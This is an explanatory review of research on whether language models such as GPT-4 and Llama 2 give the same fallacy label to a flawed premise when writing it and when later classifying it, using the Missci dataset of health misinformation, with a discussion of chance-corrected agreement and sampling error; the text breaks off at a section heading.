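# Do language models recognise the fallacies they write? Consistency between generating a flawed argument step and classifying it

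## Arguments, fallacies and the two tasks given to the model

A fallacy is an error of reasoning that can make an argument look sounder than it is. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fallacious argument on request and name the fallacy in an argument they are given. A model may be good at one task and poor at the other. It may also do both fairly well but inconsistently, giving a flaw one name when it writes the sentence and a different name when it is shown the same sentence without the label.

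A claim about vaccines provides a real example. In October 2021 Hui Jiang and Ya-Fang Mei published a laboratory study in the journal *Viruses* of the spike protein, which the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. They made human cell lines produce unusually large amounts of the protein and reported that it inhibited the repair of damaged DNA. Early in November the website Natural News claimed that the spike proteins in COVID-19 vaccines destroy DNA repair and open the way to cancer. Science Feedback objected, in *Natural News, others jump to conclusions unsupported by the study they cite*, that the study had used the viral protein, while the mRNA vaccines use a slightly modified one, and that the posts making the claim ignored the difference.

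The journal retracted the study in May 2022. The notice, Jiang and Mei's *Retraction* (2022), cites flaws in the experimental design and adds that the study never examined a full-length spike-based vaccine. The claim therefore relies on an unreliable finding. Its reasoning is also flawed, because even a reliable finding about the virus would not have settled anything about the vaccines.

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, reduce the case to three lines. Missci is a dataset of health claims that misrepresent scientific publications, and the study that introduced it also had two language models write the flawed step in such arguments and then classify it. In slightly shortened wording, the argument runs:

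- Accurate premise: the viral spike protein inhibits the repair of DNA damage.
- Fallacious premise: the spike proteins of the vaccines are as dangerous as the viral ones.
- Conclusion: the vaccines inhibit the repair of DNA damage.

An argument is a set of statements in which some (the premises) support another (the conclusion). The accurate premise is the kernel of truth in the claim, and it is accurate only in the sense that it faithfully reports what the publication found. Missci assumes that the publications are reliable, so even a finding from a retracted study can serve as an accurate premise. A fallacious premise is an inaccurate statement that the argument needs to reach its false conclusion, and a fallacy class is the named type of error in that premise. The premise above is a False Equivalence because it treats two things that share a trait as if they were equal in every relevant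 way.

The same structure fits in two formulas. Let P stand for the accurate premises, P̄ for the fallacious ones and c̄ for the false claim. Then

P ⇏ c̄, but P ∪ P̄ ⇒ c̄.

The accurate premises support the claim only when combined with the fallacious ones. Glockner and colleagues accept strong inductive support as enough for the arrow, because scientific studies rarely prove anything deductively. Anyone who wants to debunk the claim has to find P̄ and show what is wrong with it.

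### Why someone has to write the flawed step first

People who make such claims seldom write down the assumption in the middle line. A reader who accepts the vaccine claim supplies the assumption without noticing, and a reader who doesn't know which protein the researchers used has no reason to suspect there is one. Fact-checkers often write such assumptions down themselves. When Science Feedback's fact-checkers reviewed a related claim by the immunologist Byram Bridle, they listed three assumptions it depended on, including that the vaccine's spike protein damages the body in the same way as the virus's.

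Most research on automatic fallacy detection has used texts that state the flawed reasoning explicitly. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, a follow-up to Missci, criticise earlier datasets for this because real-world fallacies often go unstated. They call the difference between what a study contains and what a claim concludes from it a reasoning gap. Recognising the gap requires further information from the study, called the publication context. In the spike-protein case, this context is that the experiments used the viral protein.

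An argument can have several gaps. Another claim in Missci presents hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19, based on a study in which chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. The study used cell cultures, so the argument needs the premise that results in cells also hold in humans (a Fallacy of Composition). The study also used SARS-CoV-1, not the virus that causes COVID-19, so the argument also needs the premise that the two viruses are alike (a False Equivalence).

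The task in Missci is to state the premises that the claim would need if one took all the relevant content of the study into account. These premises describe the argument as written, which may differ from how the claimant actually reasoned. For example, someone who only skimmed the chloroquine study and never learned that it used cell cultures did not reason from cells to people. They left evidence out, which is a different fallacy.

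A language model can classify a missing premise only after someone has put it into words, and the wording can change the classification.

### The nine fallacy classes

Glockner and colleagues took their list from earlier catalogues of fallacies, including one built for climate misinformation. They began with twelve types and merged some after annotation, leaving nine classes. They merged types that were too hard to distinguish using a fact-checking article, or that were closely related and included a very rare one. The examples below are textbook ones, and the prompts to the models sometimes included them.

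| Fallacy class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The argument turns on a word or phrase with more than one meaning. | Feathers are light, and light things are not dark, so no feather is dark. |
| Impossible Expectations | It rejects a realistic solution for falling short of a perfect one. | Seat belts are a bad idea, since people still die in crashes. |
| False Equivalence | It treats two things that share a trait as equal. | Cats and jaguars are both felines, so they make much the same pet. |
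| False Dilemma | It allows only two options where there are more, or where both can hold. | You skipped church today, so you are not a good person. |
| Biased Sample Fallacy | It draws a conclusion about a population from an unrepresentative sample. | Some homeowners have expensive cars, so Americans are rich. |
| Hasty Generalization | It draws a conclusion from too small a sample. | My father smoked heavily and reached 69, so smoking is not so bad. |
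| Causal Oversimplification | It reads a cause into a mere association, or one cause into an outcome with many. | Smoking causes lung cancer, so without smoking there would be no lung cancer. |
| Fallacy of Division/Composition | It carries a property from part to whole, or from whole to part. | Hydrogen and oxygen are not wet, so water is not wet. |
| Fallacy of Exclusion | It leaves out relevant evidence that counts against the conclusion. | A job applicant lists his strengths and omits his last employer's complaints. |

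Missci leaves out some well-known fallacies, including the personal attack, the straw man and the appeal to emotion. These work by attacking, diverting or manipulating, while Missci covers only claims that rely on a credible publication. The nine remaining classes are closely related. Four of them (Biased Sample, Hasty Generalization, Division/Composition and False Equivalence) extend a result beyond what the researchers observed.

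### Two fallacies for one gap

Because the classes are similar, a single gap can fit more than one of them. Glockner and colleagues illustrate this with the spike-protein case. The premise quoted earlier mentions two proteins, the vaccine's and the virus's, and claims that they behave alike, which makes it False Equivalence. An alternative premise could refer only to "the spike protein", as in "the spike protein is harmful, and the vaccines make the body produce the spike protein". The phrase then means the viral protein in the first half of the sentence and the vaccine protein in the second, so the class is Ambiguity.

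Either premise alone closes the gap. Glockner and colleagues call fallacies interchangeable when they belong to different classes but can each explain the same gap. The chloroquine argument, by contrast, has two gaps, and each needs its own premise. Missci's 184 arguments contain 435 gaps and 550 fallacies to fill them, so a fair number of gaps have more than one accepted answer. Ambiguity and False Equivalence share a gap more often than any other pair. Hasty Generalization was the most clear-cut class, probably because fact-checkers tend to say outright when a study had too few observations.

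The Fallacy of Exclusion can almost always be applied, because every publication context contains something that undermines the claim and that the claimant can be said to have ignored. Annotators had instructions to prefer a more specific class wherever one fitted, but Exclusion was still the most common label. For example, one claim in the dataset is that the effectiveness of Pfizer's vaccine fell from 100% to 20%. The claim rests on infection numbers and ignores the high protection against severe disease that the study also reported. This could be False Equivalence, because it treats mild and severe cases as the same thing, or Exclusion, because it leaves out half of the results. Glockner and colleagues conclude that there is no clear answer until someone has worded the premise.

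If the class depends on the wording, any test of a model's labels has to use the same sentence each time. Asking the model twice about the same claim is not enough, because its two labels could rest on different premises.

### The generation call and the classification call

The Missci test does this with two separate prompts to the same model. In the first, the generation prompt, Glockner and colleagues lay out the argument as numbered premises with the claim below them. The first premise is the accurate one, the second gives the publication context, and the third is left blank. The prompt explains that the second premise casts doubt on the claim, and instructs the model to write the fallacious reasoning that would support the claim anyway. The model must also name the fallacy class from a list in the prompt. If several fallacies would work, it must list them in order of relevance.

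In the spike-protein case, the model reads that the viral protein inhibits DNA repair, that the study observed this on viral protein, and that the vaccines supposedly do the same. A good answer would give a sentence close to the False Equivalence premise above and the label "False Equivalence".

In the classification call, which comes afterwards, the model receives the claim and the accurate premise again, this time with its own sentence filling the gap. It has to identify which fallacy from the list occurs in that sentence, explain its decision and finish with the single class that fits best. The prompt includes nothing else from the model's first answer, so the model does not see the label it chose before. The prompt also does not reveal who wrote the sentence.

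Each premise therefore gets two labels from the same model. The match rate is the share of premises whose two labels are the same.

### Consistency and accuracy

A match rate measures consistency, which is agreement between a model's own answers. Accuracy is agreement between a model's answers and labels set by people. Real models can have either one without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because a model that applied the nine classes perfectly would score well on both.

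Suppose a model writes that vaccine spike proteins are as dangerous as viral ones, labels the sentence Hasty Generalization, and gives it the same label in the classification call. The model is consistent because the two labels match, but both are wrong. The sentence contains no claim about the size of a sample, and human annotators class it as False Equivalence.

Suppose the model writes the same sentence and labels it Ambiguity, but answers False Equivalence in the classification call. The two answers are inconsistent, but both are correct. Under Missci's scoring rule, the class named in the generation call is correct if it is any of the classes that annotators accepted for the gap, and they accepted both classes for this gap. The answer in the classification call matches the human label for the sentence as worded.

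Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, note that researchers usually judge language models by correctness rather than consistency. They use "self-consistency" to mean that no two statements from a system contradict each other, and they argue that a system without it is hard to trust. The same term also names an unrelated majority-voting method, which samples many answers to one question from a model and keeps the most frequent, without asking the model to judge anything it has written.

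### Why the question matters

Many AI systems have a model check its own reasoning. The model drafts an answer and is then prompted to look for mistakes in it, and the system revises or rejects the draft accordingly. This assumes that the model applies a concept such as "hasty generalization" or "unsupported step" the same way when it writes and when it judges. If it does not, the check may flag sound steps and pass bad ones more or less at random. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that misapplies a concept the same way both times will approve its own errors with no sign of the problem in the output.

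Early evidence gave reason not to take the assumption for granted. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, Chen and colleagues gave four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 the beginning of a text and five possible continuations, one of which the model itself had produced. The three smaller models picked out their own continuation about as often as chance (20%). The largest did so in 26 to 31% of cases on Wikipedia text and 30 to 37% on everyday dialogue. The result shows that a model that can produce a text may still be unable to answer questions about it, although these models are old and recognising its own words is a different task from applying a concept consistently.

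The same issue arises in training data. Poliakov and Shvai (2025), in *MisSynth*, had a language model invent new fallacious premises in the style of Missci, each labelled with a fallacy class, and then trained other models to treat those labels as correct. If the generating model would classify some of its own premises differently when shown them again, those labels are doubtful. They were evidently good enough to be useful, since a small Llama model trained on them gained more than 35 percentage points on F1, a standard measure of classification quality, when tested on Missci's human-labelled premises. However, the generating model had help from human-labelled fallacies for the same claim, which were included in its prompt.

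Glockner and colleagues envisage a fact-checking tool that shows social media users the hidden premise behind a claim and names what is wrong with it, but leaves the verdict to them. If a user reads that the vaccine claim "confuses two meanings of a term" next to a premise that plainly compares two different proteins, the explanation does not fit the premise, even if the claim is false, as the tool suggests.

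## The direct test: writing a fallacious premise, then classifying it

The Missci study contains the only known direct measurement of this consistency. Glockner and colleagues had two language models write a fallacious premise for each of 363 reasoning gaps, and then had each model classify its own premises. GPT-4 named the same fallacy class both times for about 61% of its premises. Llama 2 did so for 19% to 55%, depending on how the prompt described the fallacies. Both models date from 2023 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so these numbers are not a guide to current systems.

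### Where the arguments come from

The arguments come from Health Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists to review health and medical claims. Glockner and colleagues collected 527 of its articles, published up to January 2023, and left out articles about accurate claims. Annotators then checked 8,695 links in those articles, all to scientific publishers or other reputable sites, and found 208 publications that a claim had misrepresented.

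For each of these, at least two of three master's students (two in biology, one in linguistics) independently reconstructed the argument. They wrote the claim, the accurate premise, the publication context and the fallacious premises, and assigned each fallacious premise a fallacy class. They worked from the fact-check and did not have to read the study itself. The most experienced annotator merged the versions, and one of the study's authors checked every merged argument. Merging duplicates and dropping arguments nobody could reconstruct left 184 arguments.

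The annotators often disagreed about the class. When at least two had found the same gap, their agreement on its class was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The calculation allowed only one class per gap, so some of the disagreement comes from interchangeable fallacies, where both annotators were right. Even so, people who had worked with the nine classes for weeks did not agree on one answer, and a language model could hardly be expected to.

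Glockner and colleagues set aside 30 of the 184 arguments for choosing prompts. The other 154 arguments, with 363 of the 435 gaps, form the test set, and no publication appears in both parts. Most of the arguments concern COVID-19. Poliakov and Shvai count 454 gold premises in the test set, meaning fallacious premises that the human annotators wrote and labelled. Premises outnumber gaps because some gaps have interchangeable fallacies. The classes are very uneven, with 125 Fallacies of Exclusion and 85 False Equivalences but only 6 Impossible Expectations.

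### The models and their prompts

Glockner and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the largest version of Meta's publicly downloadable model. They stored each parameter in four bits to save memory, after finding this comparable to an eight-bit version in preliminary experiments. They set Llama 2's temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero. They used GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface with the content filter off, and did not report its temperature.

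Neither model received solved examples from the dataset. Each prompt did contain a list of the nine fallacy classes with some explanation of each, and Glockner and colleagues varied what that explanation included:

- Definitions (D) describe the error in ordinary language.
- Logical forms (L) give it as a pattern with letters. For the Fallacy of Composition, the pattern is that A belongs to B and has some property X, so B must have X as well.
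- Examples (E) are textbook cases, such as the one about seat belts.

Llama 2 ran with six combinations: D, DE, DL, DLE, L and LE. GPT-4 ran only with D, where Llama 2 had named the class most accurately, and L, where Llama 2 had written the best premises.

Glockner and colleagues also tried six versions of the task instruction with each combination, using Llama 2 on the 30 arguments they had set aside, and selected the version whose top-ranked class was correct most often. The same version did best in five of the six combinations. It tells the model to write a sentence that connects the claim and the other premises without repeating them. With LE, a version that ChatGPT had helped to reword did better by two gaps out of 72. The researchers therefore selected the prompts for accuracy, not consistency, and did not tune them for GPT-4.

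### The generation call

Each gap gets its own generation call. In the chloroquine argument, which has two gaps, the model receives one prompt stating that the experiments used cell cultures and a separate prompt stating that the virus was SARS-CoV-1. Both prompts contain the same claim and accurate premise, and the model has to supply the missing premise.

The model answers in a fixed format, writing the fallacious premise first and its fallacy class directly after it. If the model lists several pairs, the consistency test uses only the top-ranked one.

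Using only the top entry in GPT-4's list loses some information. When Glockner and colleagues counted a gap as solved if any of GPT-4's first three classes was one that the annotators accepted, its accuracy nearly doubled. GPT-4 evidently had several candidate classes for many gaps, and may have ranked them by only a small margin. But the lower-ranked classes belong to other sentences, so they cannot make up for a mismatch on the top one.

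### The classification call

The second prompt presents the argument with the model's own sentence as Premise 3. It adds that the argument may contain several fallacies and that only the one in Premise 3 counts.

Both calls describe the fallacies in the same level of detail. If the call to write the premise includes only logical forms, so does the call to classify it. Otherwise, a mismatch could arise simply because the second call gave more information about the classes.

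The classification call also requires the model to explain its choice before naming the class, whereas in the generation call it names the class immediately after writing the sentence, with no instruction to justify the choice. Models often answer differently when they reason first, so some mismatches could arise because the model labelled the same sentence once without reasoning and once with it.

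It is also unclear whether the model saw the publication context when it classified the premise. In the main text, Glockner and colleagues list the claim, the accurate premise and the generated premise as the inputs to the classification call. The prompt template that their appendix says they used to measure consistency also includes the publication context. The discrepancy makes no difference for some gaps because, according to *The Missci Dataset*, the guide to the data files, the context can be empty when the accurate premise already contains everything needed to detect the fallacy.

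For the other gaps, it could matter a good deal whether the second call included the context. Suppose a premise states that the vaccine is ineffective because infections rose. To recognise this as a Fallacy of Exclusion, the model needs to see that the study also found high protection against severe disease. If the context was absent, some mismatches arose because the model had less information in the second call than in the first.

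### How often the two labels matched

The table gives the match rate for every condition. For comparison, it also shows how often the same model, given the same information about the fallacies, chose the annotators' class for gold premises. The last column shows how often the class from the generation call was one the annotators had accepted for the gap.

| Model and prompt | Match rate | Accuracy on gold premises | Generation-call class accepted by annotators |
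|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, D | 40.5% | 57.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama 2, DE | 34.7% | 63.7% | 20.9% |
| Llama 2, DL | 41.0% | 63.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2, DLE | 19.3% | 56.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama 2, L | 54.5% | 60.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 2, LE | 43.0% | 64.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4, D | 61.2% | 73.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4, L | 61.4% | 74.4% | 29.2% |

GPT-4 was more consistent than Llama 2 in every condition, but it still gave almost four in ten of its own premises a different class when it later classified them. Llama 2's consistency depended heavily on the prompt. It was highest when the prompt included only logical forms and lowest when it included all three kinds of information.

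Except for Llama 2 in the DLE condition, the models' two labels matched each other far more often than they matched the annotators' labels. For example, GPT-4 with definitions gave matching labels for 61.2% of the gaps, but its label in the generation call was a class the annotators accepted for only 31.7%. Random guessing would have produced an accepted class 13.1% of the time. Some of GPT-4's other labels may still have been correct, because it may have found flaws that the annotators had not listed.

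Glockner and colleagues do not state how many premises each match rate covers, or how they treated an answer that named none of the nine classes. The number of premises is very likely 363, because all eight percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 363, from 70 for the lowest to 223 for the highest. Only about a third of all percentages with one decimal place do, so all eight are unlikely to fit by chance. If so, GPT-4's two conditions differ by one premise, 222 matches against 223.

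If the denominator was always 363, an unusable answer probably counted as a mismatch, which would lower the match rate without any real inconsistency between writing and classifying. Some evidence suggests that unusable answers were rare. Glockner and colleagues read 240 generation-call answers by hand, all from the D and L conditions, and only one contained no fallacious premise. Llama 2's 19.3% is harder to check because none of the hand-read answers came from the DLE condition. In that condition, though, Llama 2 classified 56.8% of the gold premises correctly with the same classification template, so it could follow the instructions.

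### Why the models did better on gold premises

Accuracy on gold premises was higher than the match rate in all eight conditions, by about 13 percentage points for GPT-4 and by 6 to 38 points for Llama 2. Glockner and colleagues take this as a sign that the generated premises were less clear-cut than the gold ones, "even by the LLMs' own judgement".

One of their examples makes this plausible. The claim that marijuana makes brain cells grow relies on a study in which a compound called HU210 had that effect in mice. An annotator wrote, "Mice and humans are both mammals. Therefore, marijuana grows brain cells in humans." This closely follows the logical form of False Equivalence, in which two things share a characteristic and are therefore treated as equal. One of the models wrote instead that, because HU210 increases the number of cells in a part of the mouse brain, any cannabis-related substance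 will do the same in humans. That sentence generalises both from one compound to all cannabis products and from mice to people, so a model would have some justification for classifying it as False Equivalence on one occasion and Fallacy of Composition on the next.

Gold premises are clear by design. The annotators chose a class and were told to write a sentence that fitted it and made the faulty reasoning explicit. They had definitions, logical forms and examples to guide them. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the logical forms and examples influenced the annotators most, since both models classified gold premises best when the prompt included those two. GPT-4 reached 77.1% with that prompt, but there is no match rate for that condition.

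Unclear sentences are only one possible cause of the difference. If GPT-4 had always labelled its own premises correctly in the generation call, and these premises had been as easy to classify as the gold ones, its match rate would have been about 74%, the same as its accuracy on gold premises. The actual rate of 61% could mean either that the premises were harder to classify or that GPT-4 wrote clear premises and mislabelled some of them. In a manual check, Glockner and colleagues found that GPT-4's label often did not fit the premise it had written, which lends some support to the second explanation.

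The comparison has two further weaknesses. The prompt included the publication context when the models classified gold premises, but may not have when the match rates were measured. If it didn't, the missing context explains some of the difference. The two sets of sentences may also contain different mixes of classes. On gold premises, GPT-4 mostly confused Ambiguity with False Equivalence and Biased Sample with Hasty Generalization. If a larger share of its own premises than of the annotators' fell into these classes, its match rate would be lower even if each sentence was as clear as a gold one.

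In a separate experiment, Glockner and colleagues asked the models to name the fallacy class for a gap without writing a premise. With definitions in the prompt, GPT-4 named an accepted class for 26.7% of the gaps. This rose to 31.7% when it also had to write the premise, and to 73.8% when it received a gold premise. The scoring was stricter in the last case, because only the class of that particular premise counted as correct. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what the flaw is, rather than in classifying one that has already been stated.

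In all six conditions, Llama 2 named an accepted class slightly more often when it did not have to write a premise. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of its premises, which often just repeated parts of the prompt.

### Limits of the experiment

If Llama 2 fills the gap by restating the accurate premise from the prompt, the sentence contains no fallacy, and no class is correct. The classification prompt is worded as if Premise 3 must contain one of the nine fallacies and doesn't allow the answer "none", so Llama 2 has to choose one anyway. That choice still counts as a match or a mismatch in the match rate.

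Missci consists entirely of misinformation, so every argument the models received contained a fallacy. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would first have to decide whether there is a fallacy at all. Their experiment cannot show whether a model that writes a flawed premise would detect the flaw unprompted, as it must when checking its own work.

The match rates are also not broken down by class. A breakdown would separate mismatches between Ambiguity and False Equivalence, which can both be reasonable readings of the same gap, from mismatches between classes that have little in common. It would also show whether some of the matches occurred by chance, as will often happen when a model favours one label. Llama 2 tended to overuse False Equivalence on gold premises and never answered Ambiguity or Impossible Expectations.

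The experiment covers two models and one subject area, and all the claims come from a single fact-checking organisation. Many of the claims had spread widely online, so both they and their rebuttals may have been in the models' training data. Glockner and colleagues report one run per condition. With 363 premises, each match rate has a margin of sampling error of plus or minus four to five percentage points. That is small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and most of the Llama 2 conditions, but too large to rank some of the Llama 2 conditions.

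There is no human benchmark either. The annotators' agreement of 0.52 is between different people who looked at the same gap, and it does not show how often an annotator would give their own sentence the same class a month later. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 61% is poor or close to the best the nine classes allow.

### Later work on the same data

No known work repeats the consistency test on Missci, although at least two later projects have used the data. In a follow-up, Glockner and colleagues keep the reconstruction task, so a model must still write the fallacious premise and name its class. Their extended dataset, MissciPlus, links the annotators' paraphrases to passages from the misrepresented publications. This makes the task more realistic, but also harder in one respect, since Glockner and colleagues found that such passages can mislead language models into accepting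 the false claim.

Their published code can run newer models, including Llama 3, and includes a small Llama 3 model that they trained to judge generated premises. The instructions for the reconstruction task don't list a step in which a model classifies a premise it wrote. A separate judge can measure how good a premise is, but not whether the model that wrote it would give it the same label.

Poliakov and Shvai worked only on classification and state that they did not evaluate premise writing, but their results show how some newer models classify the gold premises in the Missci test set. They tested five fairly small, compressed models before and after training them on the artificial premises GPT-5 had written. The training adjusted only a small set of parameters added to each model, so everything could run on a laptop.

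| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 53.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 32.6% | 72.2% |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 69.8% | 76.2% |

Before training, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3.2 already did better than the much larger Llama 2 70B, which had scored 57.7% with definitions in the prompt. None of the five models reached GPT-4's 73.8%, also scored with definitions, but four passed it after training. Only Llama 3.1 exceeded GPT-4's best result, 77.1% with logical forms and examples. Poliakov and Shvai did not test GPT-5 or any other leading model of 2025 as a classifier, so the table gives little indication of how the strongest systems would do.

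Their results by class, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, are more informative about consistency. They use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. After training, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.95 for the Fallacy of Exclusion, but it reached only 0.33 for Ambiguity and fell from 0.61 to 0.48 for False Equivalence. The last two classes are the ones that most often share a gap, and the untrained GPT-4 confused them as well. Training on hundreds of labelled sentences taught the model most of the classes, but not how to tell these two apart. A newer model could therefore score well on gold premises overall and still switch between Ambiguity and False Equivalence when it labels its own premises.

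Poliakov and Shvai have released 901 artificial premises, each with the class that GPT-5 gave it when writing it, so half of the consistency test is already done for a much newer model. The other half would be easy to run by showing GPT-5 the same sentences without their labels and asking for the class. The result would not be directly comparable with the rates for Llama 2 and GPT-4, because GPT-5 had the annotators' own fallacies for the same claim in its prompt and could model its sentences on them.

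## How to score the agreement between the two answers

The match rate is an average of ones and zeros. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the two labels for premise i agree, and 0 if they differ. For n premises, the match rate is

C = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / n.

C depends not only on how well a model recognises fallacies, but also on how many classes the prompt offers, whether the model tends to choose one of them, and how much its answers vary from run to run.

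### Correcting for chance

A model that ignored the sentence and picked one of nine classes at random would still match its own earlier label on one premise in nine. If p is the match rate that chance alone would produce, the corrected score is

(C − p) / (1 − p).

The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the most agreement above chance that a model could reach. A score of 0 means chance level, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative score means that the labels match less often than expected by chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use this formula for a similar write-then-judge test of ten newer models. They set p to 1/2 for yes/no questions and 1/5 for questions with five options.

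With nine equally likely classes, p is 1/9. GPT-4's 61.2% becomes about 0.56. Llama 2's best result, 54.5%, becomes 0.49, and its worst, 19.3%, becomes 0.09, which is barely better than guessing. On a yes/no question, a match rate of 61.2% would give a score of only 0.22.

### When a model has a favourite label

The figure of 1/9 holds if the model uses all nine classes equally often. Llama 2 probably did not, since it overused False Equivalence on gold premises.

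If a model picks one class 60% of the time in both calls and each of the other eight 5% of the time, regardless of the sentence, both calls will pick the favourite in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and the same other class in 8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2% of cases. Chance agreement is therefore 38%, and a match rate of 54.5% gives a chance-corrected score of only about 0.27. If the favourite's share were 72% and the others had 3.5% each, the same match rate would give a score of about 0.04.

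Even a model with no bias toward particular classes would use some more than others, because some fallacies are more common in the data. If both calls used the classes in the same proportions as the gold premises, almost half of which are Exclusion or False Equivalence, chance agreement would be at least 0.16. The exact figure depends on how the remaining premises are divided among the other classes.

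| Match rate | Nine equally common classes (p = 0.11) | Annotators' proportions (p = 0.16) | One class at 60% (p = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.2% (GPT-4, definitions) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 54.5% (Llama 2, logical forms) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 19.3% (Llama 2, all three) | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.30 |

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the general form of this correction. It takes p from the labels that the two calls actually produced. If gₖ is the share of premises that the generation call assigns to class k, and hₖ is the share that the classification call assigns to it, then

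p = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + g₉h₉.

The shares can differ between the calls. Suppose a model names False Equivalence 60% of the time when it writes and Exclusion 60% of the time when it classifies, and names every other class 5% of the time in each call. Chance agreement then drops to 0.08, and the match rate cannot exceed 45%.

Calculating kappa requires the label counts from both calls, but Glockner and colleagues report only the match rates. Their results therefore cannot be properly corrected for chance agreement, and the 0.56 for GPT-4 is an estimate that relies on an assumption about its labels.

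The match rate and kappa also have to cover the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers and found that kappa was far below the percentage agreement with people. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Much of that gap probably arises because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie. With three equally common labels, correcting 84.9% agreement for chance would only lower it to a kappa of 0.77.

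When one label dominates, kappa can be low even though the two sets of labels nearly always agree. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same texts. In one category nearly all their answers were "false", so their percentage agreement was high, but kappa was low because they disagreed about which few texts to label "true". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with two alternatives for its deliberately skewed data. PABAK sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of classes, or 1/9 for nine classes. Gwet's AC1 assumes less chance agreement when the labels are skewed.

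For the invented model with a 60% favourite and a match rate of 54.5%, kappa is 0.27, PABAK 0.49 and AC1 0.51. Which measure is fairest depends on the cause of the skew. If the model tends to name Exclusion whatever the premise, those matches should be discounted, as they are in kappa. But kappa understates the agreement if most of the premises the model wrote really do leave out evidence. The counts alone are not enough to tell which is the case, so someone has to read the premises.

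### Sampling error

The premises in the test are a sample, and a different set of arguments would have given a different match rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate as

SE = √(C(1 − C) / n).

For 61.2% of 363 premises, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 66%. Correcting for chance increases the standard error slightly, to about 0.03 for GPT-4's score of 0.56.

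The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). GPT-4's match rates with definitions and with logical forms differ by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The two prompts may still not work equally well, because a true difference of five points in either direction would also fit the data. Llama 2's rates with the same two prompts, 40.5% and 54.5%, differ by 14 points, or nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

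Anyone with the individual results could make the comparison more precise by taking the difference item by item, as Miller recommends. Both prompts covered the same gaps, so this would remove the variation caused by some items being harder than others.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but gaps in the same argument are not fully independent because they share a claim and an accurate premise. In two of the three benchmarks Miller examined, accounting for such groups roughly doubled or tripled the standard error. The effect on Missci would be smaller because an argument has only 2.4 gaps on average. If the gaps in each argument either all matched or all failed to match, the standard error of GPT-4's rate would be about 4 points instead of 2.6. Even then, the 14-point difference for Llama 2 would be more than twice its standard error.

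A simple remedy is to resample whole arguments instead of single gaps when estimating the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Repeat runs set a ceiling

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different labels. Suppose a model classifies a premise as False Equivalence in eight runs out of ten and as Ambiguity in the other two. If it gave the label False Equivalence when it wrote the premise, the expected match rate for that premise is 80%. Any other original label would give a lower rate. The match rate therefore can't be expected to exceed the share of runs that give the most common label, averaged over all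 premises.

If the generation call varies in the same way, the expected agreement rate falls further, to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The model's two answers then differ on about a third of attempts, even though it applies the two concepts identically in both roles.

Mancoridis and Hitzig checked the stability of their tests by running 200 of them five times each. On average, 92.3% of a test's runs gave its most common result. Since each result was either a match or a mismatch, this implies that two runs of the same test would agree between 85% and 88% of the time. A choice among nine classes leaves more room for variation. The equivalent figure for Missci is unknown, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's 39% mismatch is run-to-run noise.

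Setting the temperature to zero, as Glockner and colleagues did for Llama 2, partly hides the problem. The model in the example would then almost always answer False Equivalence in both calls and get a perfect score on that premise, although its underlying uncertainty is the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and recommends averaging over several answers instead. In his worked example, four answers per question halve the variance and an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds, so a few are enough. Zero temperature also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Norman and colleagues used it throughout, and the average reliability of their judges across repeated runs was 0.94 on one benchmark and 0.91 on a harder one.

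### Partial credit for interchangeable fallacies

Unlike Missci's accuracy score, the match rate does not account for interchangeable fallacies. A switch between Ambiguity and False Equivalence lowers the match rate as much as a switch between Ambiguity and Hasty Generalization.

Weighted kappa can give partial credit, for example half a point when the two labels are Ambiguity and False Equivalence. The chance level, p, then has to rise too. With nine equally common classes, half credit for this one pair raises p from 11.1% to 12.3%. If every class had a partner that earned full credit, p would be 22.2%.

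Partial credit is harder to justify for agreement than for accuracy, because both labels refer to the same sentence. It makes sense only where that sentence supports both readings. Reporting a strict match rate alongside a lenient one would show how many mismatches are of this kind.

### Nine classes or a yes/no question

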